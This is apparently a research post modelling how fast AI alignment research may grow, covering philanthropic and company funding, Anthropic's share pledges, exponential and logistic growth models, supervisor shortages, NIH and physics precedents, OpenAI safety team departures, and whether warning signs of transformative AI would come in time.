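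Higher spending may still add little research labour, partly because Coefficient encourages grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries.

### Governments and AI companies

Government grants for alignment seem to be small, though no one publishes a full total. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, but this includes contributions from philanthropists and from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The institute doesn't say how much each one gave. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Governments also pay the staff of their own AI institutes, who test models as well as studying alignment.

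The companies' outside grants are modest too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a joint AI Safety Fund with philanthropists in late 2023, and the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund at just over $10 million. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. NVIDIA has promised more, $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain, but in computing power, which NVIDIA valued itself.

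Most of what companies spend on safety is internal, and they disclose very little about it. Anthropic has disclosed more than most, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July.

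A small share of Anthropic's compute may still be worth a lot of money. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that goes to serving customers. If research and development took half, 6% of it would be about $1.2 billion a year, roughly the cautious total for all philanthropic funding. If it took a fifth, the figure would be about $480 million.

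These figures are based on one week of data from one company, which decided what to count as safety. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% doesn't measure the company's overall safety effort.

Staff costs would add about another $370 million a year if each of the 373 safety staff in Parmy Olson's count cost $1 million in pay and overheads. The $1 million figure is a guess and could be low, since Berger wrote that people working on safety at the big companies could earn millions.

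Companies may therefore spend at least as much on safety as philanthropists do, but with only one year of figures, no one can calculate how fast that spending is growing. You found that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. Safety compute would have grown just as fast if its share had stayed at 6%, but Anthropic hasn't published the share for any earlier year.

### New money from the AI companies' shares

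Coefficient is planning for a "wave" of new philanthropic funding but says the size and timing are unclear. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, published in October, Bradley Olson (2026) expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the largest charitable organisations in the world. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, so some of this money now has a market value, but donors can't yet use most of it.

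Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traced the status of donations planned by Anthropic, its employees and its founders. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund that has no timetable for giving them away. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching contributions could add $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing. The founders' shares may stay locked for up to a year.

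Even after spring 2027, the money may reach charities slowly. Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charity later, with no deadline for paying out. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021. Its listed grants for 2025 total only $7 million, although it also spends money on its own work. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, says that putting philanthropic money to use is hard.

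How much will go to alignment is even less certain. Charities working on poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for the windfall. Anthropic itself has recently committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to fellowships at nonprofits and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, none of which is for alignment research.

At the share price on 23 November, the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching contributions were worth about $144 billion. If donors spent 1% of that on AI safety over ten years, the field would gain about $140 million a year, a modest addition to the 2026 total. If they spent 10%, it would gain $1.4 billion a year, which would more than double the cautious estimate. So the effect on the field depends much more on which causes the donors choose than on the $12 billion the shares lost in their first few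 days of trading.

### What the funding figures imply for the trajectory

The funding figures fit continued growth much better than flattening, at least until 2028. Commitments are rising faster than headcount ever has, and multi-year grants will keep spending high even if new commitments fall. Coefficient's staff say they are speeding up because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, which could also be an early sign of an emergency surge.

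Growth in safety funding will have to slow well before 2030, though funding may keep rising. At the present rate of 144% a year, Coefficient's $1 billion would become $35 billion by 2030. Pollard cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, but that figure covers all causes.

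When growth in funding slows depends on very few people. Coefficient provided about 70% of the 2025 total in the table and will provide between 56% and 80% of the 2026 total. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. If the proportions are similar for AI, Moskovitz and Tuna are providing about $800 million of the field's funding in 2026. On the cautious estimate, halving that contribution would cut total commitments by almost a third.

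A forecaster has two completed years of data and a forecast for a third, and most of the rise reflects decisions by one couple and its advisers. If the money came from hundreds of donors of similar size, their separate decisions would largely average out, and a fitted trend would be a better guide to future funding. AI safety still relies too heavily on one funder, although Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told Pollard that people in effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, have learned not to do this.

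New donors would reduce that dependence, but many of them hold shares in the same industry. Anthropic's fund and its employees' pledges consist of Anthropic shares, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. A slump in AI shares would reduce the value of all these holdings at once, as FTX's collapse hit everyone who relied on the Future Fund. Some funders are less exposed. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and the German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, but both are small next to Coefficient.

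The link to share prices could also increase funding if transformative AI arrives early, because AI shares would probably be worth most if AI progress were fast. A projection that uses the same funding path for every arrival date would leave out this effect.

Headcount is still a better guide than funding to the growth rate g in the continued-growth trajectory, because the model measures effort in researcher-years. Given the funding figures, a shortage of money is unlikely to slow hiring in 2027 or 2028. For later years, calculating separate results with and without the new AI money makes more sense than extrapolating from three years of one funder's commitments.

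## The assumption of continued exponential growth

Continued growth is the easiest trajectory to calculate, because today's effort rate and its growth rate fix the whole path. The formulas are simplest when growth compounds continuously:

e(t) = e₀ · exp(kt), with k = ln(1 + g)

If effort grows 25% a year, which is close to the best estimate of the field's recent growth, k is 0.223. If it doubles every year, k is 0.693.

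If effort has always grown at this rate, cumulative effort by date T is

C(T) = (e₀/k) · exp(kT)

At T = 0 this gives the past stock, C₀ = e₀/k. With 25% growth, all past work equals about four and a half years of work at today's rate. For the 620 FTEs on McAleese's 2025 list, that is 2,800 researcher-years, between the 1,900 and 3,400 from the two reconstructions of past staff numbers.

### Half of all effort falls in the last doubling time

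Cumulative effort doubles every ln 2/k years, which is 3.1 years at 25% annual growth, so half of all the work before the deadline is done in the last doubling time.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price noticed the same effect in science as a whole. In 1963 he wrote that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). If science doubles every 15 years, it doubles three times during a 45-year career, so seven-eighths of all the work done by the end of that career was done during it. If alignment research grows 25% a year, an alignment researcher would see the same share done in just over nine years.

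To get the completion probability, suppose required effort is log-uniform over the three tenfold ranges above the work already done. Then

Completion probability = ln(C(T)/C₀) / ln(1,000) = kT / 6.91

If research effort grows 25% a year, each additional year before transformative AI arrives adds 3.2 percentage points to the completion probability, which reaches 50% after 15.5 years. If effort doubles yearly, each additional year adds 10 points. The completion probability depends heavily on the growth rate. For a deadline ten years away, it is 26% at 20% growth and 49% at 40% growth.

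Since the probability rises in a straight line, a forecaster can use the average arrival date without error. For example, if arrival is equally likely in two years or in twenty, the probabilities are 6% and 65%, which average to the same 36% as a certain arrival in year eleven. This works as long as every plausible date falls within the 31 years it takes cumulative effort to reach the upper limit.

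The gain from a delay also depends on its cause. A slump in AI investment might postpone transformative AI by a year, but it would probably slow the growth of alignment research too, and the delay would then add less than 3.2 points.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked how to divide AI safety work between two scenarios, one in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years and one in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. The answer depended on whether work done now leads to more work later.

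Both models start by multiplying the probability p of facing each problem by the chance that one extra unit of work solves it. With logarithmic returns, that chance is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will receive.

The direct-value model assumes that extra work now has no effect on how much other people do later. If r is the total work a problem will receive, past and future, and n is the relevance of work done today, then the value v of an extra unit compares as follows:

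v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The area-growth model assumes that attention breeds attention. If someone raises the total work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher than it would have been at every later date. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase is worth the same however large the total is, so the deadline drops out of the formula. What matters instead is h, the work done so far, because one unit is a bigger percentage of a smaller stock:

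v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, supplied estimates of the four ratios.

| Ratio | What it compares | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Probability of facing the problem | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Relevance of work done now | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work the problem will receive | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
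| h(L)/h(S) | Work already done | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI. The area-growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work aimed at later AI about 1.5 times as valuable.

Changing a single input can reverse either result. The direct-value result falls to 0.46 if the median for total work is replaced with the lowest estimate, 1.4. The area-growth result reverses if the ratio of past work is raised from 3 to 6.5, one respondent's estimate. Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He also noted that the area-growth model makes two doubtful assumptions, that growth comes mainly from within the area and that it never levels off, and that both favour work on later AI.

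The respondents don't seem to have expected decades of fast growth either. The midpoints of the two periods, 10 and 45 years, are 35 years apart. A tenfold difference in total work over 35 years implies growth of about 7% a year, and even the highest estimate, thirtyfold, implies 10%. Growth of 25% a year would have made the ratio about 2,500. The comparison is loose because the totals are weighted by relevance and cover two different problems, but the gap between 30 and 2,500 is very large.

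### Growth from within and growth from outside

Continued exponential growth requires existing researchers to bring in new ones at a steady rate per person. It also requires enough suitable recruits to sustain that rate, and newcomers who are as productive as existing researchers.

Alignment research could plausibly grow from within. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) modelled movements that spread largely because people who know and like an idea tell others about it. Alignment researchers also supervise trainees, start organisations and publish work that attracts students.

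The value of an extra researcher depends greatly on what drives the field's growth. Suppose the deadline is ten years away and the field grows by 25% a year. If all growth comes from existing researchers bringing in new ones, one extra researcher today and the recruits who follow do about 37 researcher-years of work by the deadline. If outside events drive the growth, the extra researcher adds only ten. The field's total effort is the same in both cases for as long as the outside events continue.

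Outside events probably explain much of the growth since 2020. If existing staff brought in new people at a steady rate per head, the field would grow by the same percentage each year, but the percentage has risen. In two reconstructions of past staff numbers, the field grew by 22% or 26% a year from 2015 to 2020, and by 32% or 51% a year from 2020 to 2025. Both reconstructions are rough, but both show faster growth in the later period. During that period, language models became widely used, and donors with new fortunes from technology and cryptocurrency expanded their giving.

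Applications to training programmes also point to outside causes. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who built up the fellowship programme MATS, puts annual growth in applications at 1.8-fold for would-be fellows and 2.2-fold for mentors, and growth in deployed research talent at only 1.25-fold. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a steeper rise in applications to MATS, roughly 20-fold over three years, or 2.7-fold a year. If researchers already in the field were the main source of applicants, applications should have grown about as fast as the field. The programme's growing reputation may explain some of the difference, but news about AI is a likelier source of so much new interest. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists university groups and workshops among the routes into the field, but also podcasts and the scenario *AI 2027*,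 which are often a person's first introduction to the subject.

Existing researchers, however, provide most of the field's training capacity, because they supply most of the supervisors and hiring organisations that new researchers need. Applicants far outnumber places, so a modest fall in public interest would take some time to slow hiring, while a fall in funding would slow it much sooner.

Exponential growth in a research field can stop when outside support stops rising, as it did in American physics. Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, counted about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900, 100 in 1930 and 1,000 in 1970. Scientists' successes in the Second World War had persuaded the federal government to fund basic research, and the GI Bill had paid for a generation of veterans to attend college. Growth then "stopped cold", and the number stayed around 1,000 for the next two decades.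 Extrapolating the earlier curve would have given a million a year by 2050. A forecaster in 1969 would have had 70 years of data supporting that curve, whereas the alignment field has about 15.

### How many recruits are left

The pool of possible recruits looks large for now. MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to Transformer, so many of the people it rejects could presumably do useful research. Many of the 519,000 AI developers that CSET counted in the United States already have most of the necessary technical skills.

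Even with a large pool of potential researchers, growth may not stay exponential for long. If new members join through contact with existing ones, recruitment slows as fewer people remain to be reached. A simple model multiplies the growth rate by (1 − N/M), where N is the field's size and M is the number of people who could ever join. With 1,000 researchers and 10,000 possible members, growth falls from 25% to 22.5%, a change too small to detect in any existing headcount. With 5,000 researchers, it falls to 12.5%. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) reviews more detailed models that treat a research topic like an infection. For many parameter values, the number of active researchers follows an S-curve, and when contact or recruitment is very high, it grows almost linearly.

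Data on other fields are less discouraging than they first appear. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) found that the same rise-and-fall curve fitted 66 of 72 fields on a large preprint server. But the study included only fields that had peaked at least three years before the data ended, which left out any field that was still rising. It also measured each field's share of all papers on the server. The total doubled every six years, so a field's share could fall while its output kept growing.

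By their figures, a field that keeps a constant share of the server's papers grows by about 12% a year. To grow at 25%, it would have to double its share roughly every six and a half years and keep drawing people away from other subjects.

Science as a whole has kept expanding for longer than Price expected. ASBMB's *Millions of new scientific discoveries every year* puts growth in published articles at 8% to 9% a year since 1980. The number of journals, however, fell far short of Price's curve, which pointed to a million by 2000. Goodstein counted only about 40,000 in 1994. So predictions that exponential growth must soon end have sometimes been wrong, but the sustained growth in articles was about a third as fast as the alignment field's growth.

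### What newcomers add

Even if headcount keeps growing, useful research may grow more slowly. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, give a reason that doesn't depend on newcomers being less able. In their model, each of N researchers has a whole-number level of knowledge. At random moments, a researcher either copies the level of someone further ahead or raises their own by one.

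In the most favourable version, everyone can see who is in front. Those behind copy the leaders, and only the leaders try anything new. The frontier then advances at a speed of about

√(2N/π)

Doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 41% faster, because a larger community advances more quickly and its members spend more of their time catching up. The share of actions that advance the frontier falls from about 8% with 100 researchers to 0.8% with 10,000.

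The size of the community matters even less when researchers can't see who is ahead and so copy someone at random. If they split their actions evenly between copying and innovating, two researchers advance at a speed of 0.72, and no community, however large, can exceed 1.36.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for alignment, because the model assumes that knowledge builds in a single sequence, while alignment includes many questions that separate groups can study at once. But Nunn and colleagues also cite Chu and Evans, who found that real fields with more researchers made slower progress per researcher, even when the fields were equally mature. In a 2017 foreword to the movement-growth article, Cotton-Barratt added that larger movements spend more on communication and coordination, so doubling a movement's size might do much less than double its value.

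Some people in AI safety have argued since 2022 that rapid growth would lower the field's average quality. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues in response that funders and training programmes can enforce high standards, that most smart people don't work on AI safety yet, and that growth would increase the field's total impact even if average quality fell. That is a good argument for growing the field, but a projection that counts every researcher-year equally assumes that average quality holds steady.

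If useful output rises only with the square root of headcount, as under Price's law, 25% annual growth in headcount produces 12% annual growth in output. If required effort, now measured in output, still spans three orders of magnitude, each year before the deadline adds 1.6 percentage points to the completion probability instead of 3.2. A forecaster who predicts headcount correctly but assumes output grows in proportion to it would therefore overestimate the yearly gain by a factor of two.

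### Headcounts in 2035 and 2045

Extrapolating from the 620 technical FTEs of 2025 shows how much each growth rate asks for.

| Growth per year | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,500 | 3,800 | 24,000 |
| 25% | 1,900 | 5,800 | 54,000 |
| 40% | 3,300 | 18,000 | 520,000 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 630,000 | 650 million |

The number of technical safety researchers can't double every year for long. By 2035 there would be more of them worldwide than there are AI developers in the United States today, and by 2045 they would make up about one in every 14 people alive. Price similarly warned that further growth of science at the old rate would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog".

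Growth of 25% a year is believable until 2035. It would produce 5,800 researchers, fewer than the 8,000 employees OpenAI planned to have by the end of 2026. At a guess of $500,000 each for pay, computing power and overheads, they would cost $2.9 billion a year, about twice what philanthropists are committing in 2026. Some in the field want it to grow faster. *AI safety undervalues founders* discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At the current 25%, it would become six times larger in that time.

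The projection of 54,000 researchers in 2045 is less plausible. They would cost $27 billion a year at the same guessed cost per researcher, and the field would have grown 87-fold in 20 years, whereas American physics took 70 years to increase its yearly doctorates 100-fold. This could still happen if the AI industry grows just as fast, since safety researchers would then be no larger a share of the people working on AI than they are now. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects transformative AI in the 2040s should not assume that 25% annual growth will continue until it arrives.

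## The assumption that growth flattens

If growth slows steadily as a field fills up, as in the simple recruitment model above, the effort rate follows a logistic curve:

e(t) = M / (1 + A · exp(−rt)), with A = (M − e₀)/e₀

Here M is the ceiling, e₀ is today's effort rate, and r is the growth rate the field would have far below the ceiling. The field adds the most people per year when it reaches half the ceiling, and fewer each year after that.

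A logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential when it is far below its ceiling. The table below shows the modeled past and future size of a field of 1,000 technical safety researchers, now growing at 25% a year, with two different ceilings and with none.

| Ceiling | Five years ago | In five years | In ten years | Researcher-years over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 260 | 2,200 | 2,800 | 21,000 |
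| 10,000 | 310 | 2,800 | 5,700 | 30,000 |
| None | 330 | 3,100 | 9,300 | 37,000 |

The three versions of the past differ by less than 30%, while the two reconstructions of the field's size in 2020 differ by a factor of nearly two. Past headcounts therefore can't show which curve the field is on. A few more years of data may not help much either. After three years, a field with a ceiling of 3,000 would be only 11% smaller than one with no ceiling, while estimates of safety staff at the AI companies currently differ by a factor of four.

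Flattening reduces cumulative effort proportionally less than it reduces the final number of researchers. After ten years, the field with no ceiling has 3.3 times as many researchers as the field with a ceiling of 3,000, but has done only 1.8 times as much work.

### Recruits, money and absorption

Growth could level off if the field runs out of suitable recruits or money, or if it can't train and manage new people fast enough.

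Recruits don't seem to be running out. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many also leave places empty, which could mean few applicants are good enough. But a few programmes get thousands of applications per cohort, and staff with little time for each one will miss good candidates. Some of the caution about admitting people may be deliberate. Ord warned that a movement that grows too quickly might change its core values or become more likely to collapse.

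Money is unlikely to limit growth before 2029, but it could after that, since the field depends on a few donors. Distributing the money is already difficult because only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers.

In the next few years, the most likely limit on growth is how quickly the field can put new funding to use. The terms of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution suggest that the funder considered this. According to Resolution, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

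### How a shortage of supervisors limits growth

Most of the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 are early in their careers. Because few senior researchers are free to supervise them, hiring managers choose the few candidates who can already work independently. Research managers, who keep projects on track and look after the people doing them, are especially hard to find, even though they don't need to be great researchers.

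A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose each senior researcher can supervise s juniors, and a junior needs n years to become senior. A share q of the juniors stay and become senior, and a share a of the original seniors are still in the field after n years. The number of seniors then multiplies by a + qs every n years, so the highest sustainable growth rate is

g = (a + qs)^(1/n) − 1

If a field has 100 seniors with two juniors each, training takes five years, and 80% of both groups stay, then after five years 160 juniors have become senior and 80 of the original seniors remain. These 240 seniors can supervise 480 juniors, so the field has grown from 300 people to 720, or 19% a year. The table gives the maximum growth rate for other cases with the same 80% retention.

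| Juniors per senior | Three years to become senior | Five years to become senior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% a year | 10% a year |
| 2 | 34% a year | 19% a year |
| 3 | 47% a year | 26% a year |

The 80% figure for juniors is probably optimistic. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and taking a first job in the field is easier than staying long enough to lead projects. The 80% figure for seniors is a guess.

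The model limits the field's growth rate but not its size. Growth stays exponential as long as every senior trains enough juniors to more than replace the seniors who leave. In the example with two juniors per senior, growth would stop only if the share of juniors who became senior fell from 80% to 10%. A shortage of supervisors is therefore a reason to use a lower growth rate, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a flat trajectory.

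Even so, the shortage would leave many fellows without a research job. With growth as in the example, a field of 1,000 people would open about 180 junior posts each year, and a field of 2,000, the top of the range for the end of 2026, would open about 360. Some fellows take several programmes or go into other kinds of work, but there would still be more than five graduates for every post.

Data from MATS suggest that supervisors may be less scarce than this. MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in its Winter 2024 cohort. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so mentors increased fivefold while fellows nearly doubled. However, mentoring someone for a few months alongside other work is a much smaller commitment than supervising a junior employee for years. The field has also grown by 20% to 40% a year since 2022, mostly faster than the 19% in the example,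 so either juniors become senior in less than five years, which is plausible in such a young field, or many seniors arrive from elsewhere.

### When money grows faster than the supply of researchers

If a field has plenty of money and few experienced researchers, employers will bid up those researchers' pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that this happened with US government research funding. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so much of the extra money went into higher wages. The effect was strongest in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee calculated that estimates that ignored the wage increases could overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50%.

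Extra money buys more labour when people respond more readily to pay. If salaries have to rise by 1% to attract 1% more researchers, doubling the wage budget raises both the number of researchers and everyone's pay by 41%. If salaries have to rise by 2% to attract 1% more researchers, doubling the budget adds only 26% more researchers.

Higher pay at one employer also affects the others. In Goolsbee's data, government funding raised costs even for firms that received none of it, and those firms did less research as a result. Something similar could happen in alignment. NeuronFeed reports that Resolution pays more than nonprofits and universities usually do, but less than AI companies do once equity is included. Smaller groups would have to match Resolution's salaries or lose staff.

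Between 1998 and 2003, the US government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66% after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found that the workforce grew much less. The number of postdocs, who do much of the laboratory work, rose by 18% in biology, and the number of senior faculty in the life sciences rose by 13%. The number of principal investigators, who run the labs, barely changed.

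Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the extra money increased scientific output. Biomedical publications from American labs kept growing at a steady rate. But nobody knows how many papers the labs would have published without the increase, or whether the quality of the research improved, so the doubling may have achieved more than the publication count reflects.

The slump that followed did more obvious damage. The budget stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value by 10.9%. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate for grant applications fell from 35% to 24% among experienced researchers and from 21% to 15% among newcomers. Scientists applied more often to compensate. By 2007, those who won a grant had submitted roughly two proposals to get it, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by Freeman and Van Reenen in *Issues in Science and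 Technology*.

Young researchers suffered most. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen thought at most 20% to 30% of the larger group trained in the 2000s could expect an academic research position. If only 25% of juniors became senior in the alignment example, growth would fall from 19% to 5% a year, which is close to flattening.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth because the cost of expanding a field rises faster than the size of the expansion. If the cost rises with the square of the number of people added each year, hiring 500 people in one year costs five times as much as hiring 100 a year for five years. The argument is weaker for alignment, because a funder who expects transformative AI in three years doesn't have five years to spread the hiring over. But Coefficient's commitments have grown nearly sixfold in two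 years, far faster than the NIH budget did, so any slump afterwards could be worse.

### Where the staff of OpenAI's safety teams went

AI companies can also shrink the field by closing safety teams. OpenAI has done this more than once since 2024, although the number of people involved was small and many kept working on safety.

The best-known case is Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, as Fortune (2024) reported. Leike took what Fortune described as an almost identical role at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024)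 that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

The 14 people who left were 2% to 3% of the technical safety field at the time, but the field lost fewer than 14 because some of them, like Leike, moved to safety jobs elsewhere. Others may have left the field. John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in August 2024 but left six months later for Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety, also went there, according to Obsolete. Losing people this senior does extra harm because they also train juniors. If each senior researcher supervises two juniors, the field loses two training places along with each senior researcher.

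The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in early 2026 matters less than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's job was to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam has since left the company.

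In a more recent case, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody seems to have lost their job, and the team's former head now studies AI systems that improve themselves. Splitting up the team may make it easier for managers to ignore warnings, but it has little effect on the amount of research.

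Parmy Olson counts about 200 safety staff still at OpenAI, but probably defines safety staff much more broadly than Kokotajlo does, so the two figures don't show how fast the staff grew.

### Ways around the shortage of senior researchers

People who think growth can continue have several replies to the supervision problem, the simplest of which is to pay more. Higher pay can keep experienced people from leaving and attract outsiders, but it adds nothing to the field's total when one safety group hires from another. Resolution itself began partly by drawing on existing groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus joined forces to start it, under the name Sequent. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes how it has since taken in an existing group of theorists. A large new organisation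 may do better work than the groups it replaces, but counting new organisations would overstate growth because some of their researchers were already in the field.

When experienced people leave AI companies to start safety organisations, they can create jobs for junior researchers, and those who used to work on making models more capable also add to the field's senior researchers. However, a founder who already worked on safety at a company may only move the shortage of senior researchers to that company. More of Anthropic's employees may be able to afford to leave once they can sell their shares. To encourage founders, MATS has added a track for people who want to start organisations or build up the field.

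Mathematicians could help more quickly, because many already know how to run a research group. AI systems now prove so many theorems that some mathematicians are looking for other work. If 50 experienced mathematicians a year could switch to alignment and start supervising at once, they would add 15% to a field of 330 senior researchers in the first year. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, is already leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI and calls AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*.

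Few other mathematicians are likely to move into alignment soon. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion from 2026, a mathematician reported that senior colleagues were joining AI companies without having thought about the risks at all. The mathematician mainly hoped to talk them out of it, and thought recruiting them for alignment would be much harder. Other participants thought many of the open theoretical problems were too vague or too difficult to hand to newcomers. But one reply announced a public collection of more than 100 pages of problems for mathematicians, drafted with the help of AI. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, also runs training programmes. If mathematicians need a year or two of guidance first, they will add to the demand for supervisors before they reduce it.

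AI tools and research managers could let each senior supervise more people. At MATS, research managers meet fellows every week and report to their mentors. If training takes five years, going from two juniors per senior to three would raise the growth limit from 19% to 26% a year. AI tools may also let seniors work without juniors, which would raise output now but leave fewer people to become senior later. Resolution is betting on automation and argues that better theory would make it possible to automate more of the research.

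### Signs of flattening in 2025 and 2026

No series for 2025 or 2026 shows the field levelling off. The flat end of McAleese's headcount chart comes from how the chart was made. Training is still expanding. MATS is moving to three cohorts a year, and Anthropic's fellowship has had more than 200 participants since it started in early 2025. Funding is growing even faster. The clearest decline was at a single company, OpenAI, whose AGI safety staff shrank in 2024.

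But most of these series measure people and money entering the field, which could keep rising after the amount of research had levelled off. During the NIH doubling, for example, the number of postdocs rose while the number of principal investigators barely changed. A yearly count of people who lead alignment projects would be a better test, as would the share of fellows who still have a research job two years later. Neither figure seems to exist for the field as a whole.

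For deadlines before 2030, modeling the supervisor shortage as slower growth, perhaps 10% to 35% a year, makes more sense than modeling it as a ceiling. Effort would level off that soon only if funding fell sharply or many senior researchers left. For deadlines in the late 2030s or beyond, flattening is much more plausible, because continued growth would require the field to keep finding donors, recruits and supervisors for another decade or more.

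## The assumption of a late emergency surge

Even a field that has levelled off could start growing again, and quickly, if people saw transformative AI coming. Someone who expects this can treat today's headcount as almost irrelevant, since most of the work would come from people who haven't started yet. The argument has four premises:

1. A sign that transformative AI is near appears early enough for people to respond.
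2. People with money and talent believe it.
3. They put their resources into alignment and not into building AI faster.
4. The field can absorb those resources before the deadline.

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only 41%. But each premise can also hold in part. For example, a warning might bring in money but not experienced researchers, which would produce a small surge.

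### Whether a sign would appear in time

The best-known argument against an early sign is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky argues that visible smoke is a more reliable sign of fire than a ringing alarm. People still leave the building when the alarm rings, because each person knows that all the others have heard it too and nobody will look foolish for going.

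The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many warning signs but no event that everyone would treat as an alarm, because people can always explain a milestone away. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, the main lesson was that chess needed less intelligence than people had thought. Even inventors can fail to foresee their own success. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction,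 and three years later he produced one.

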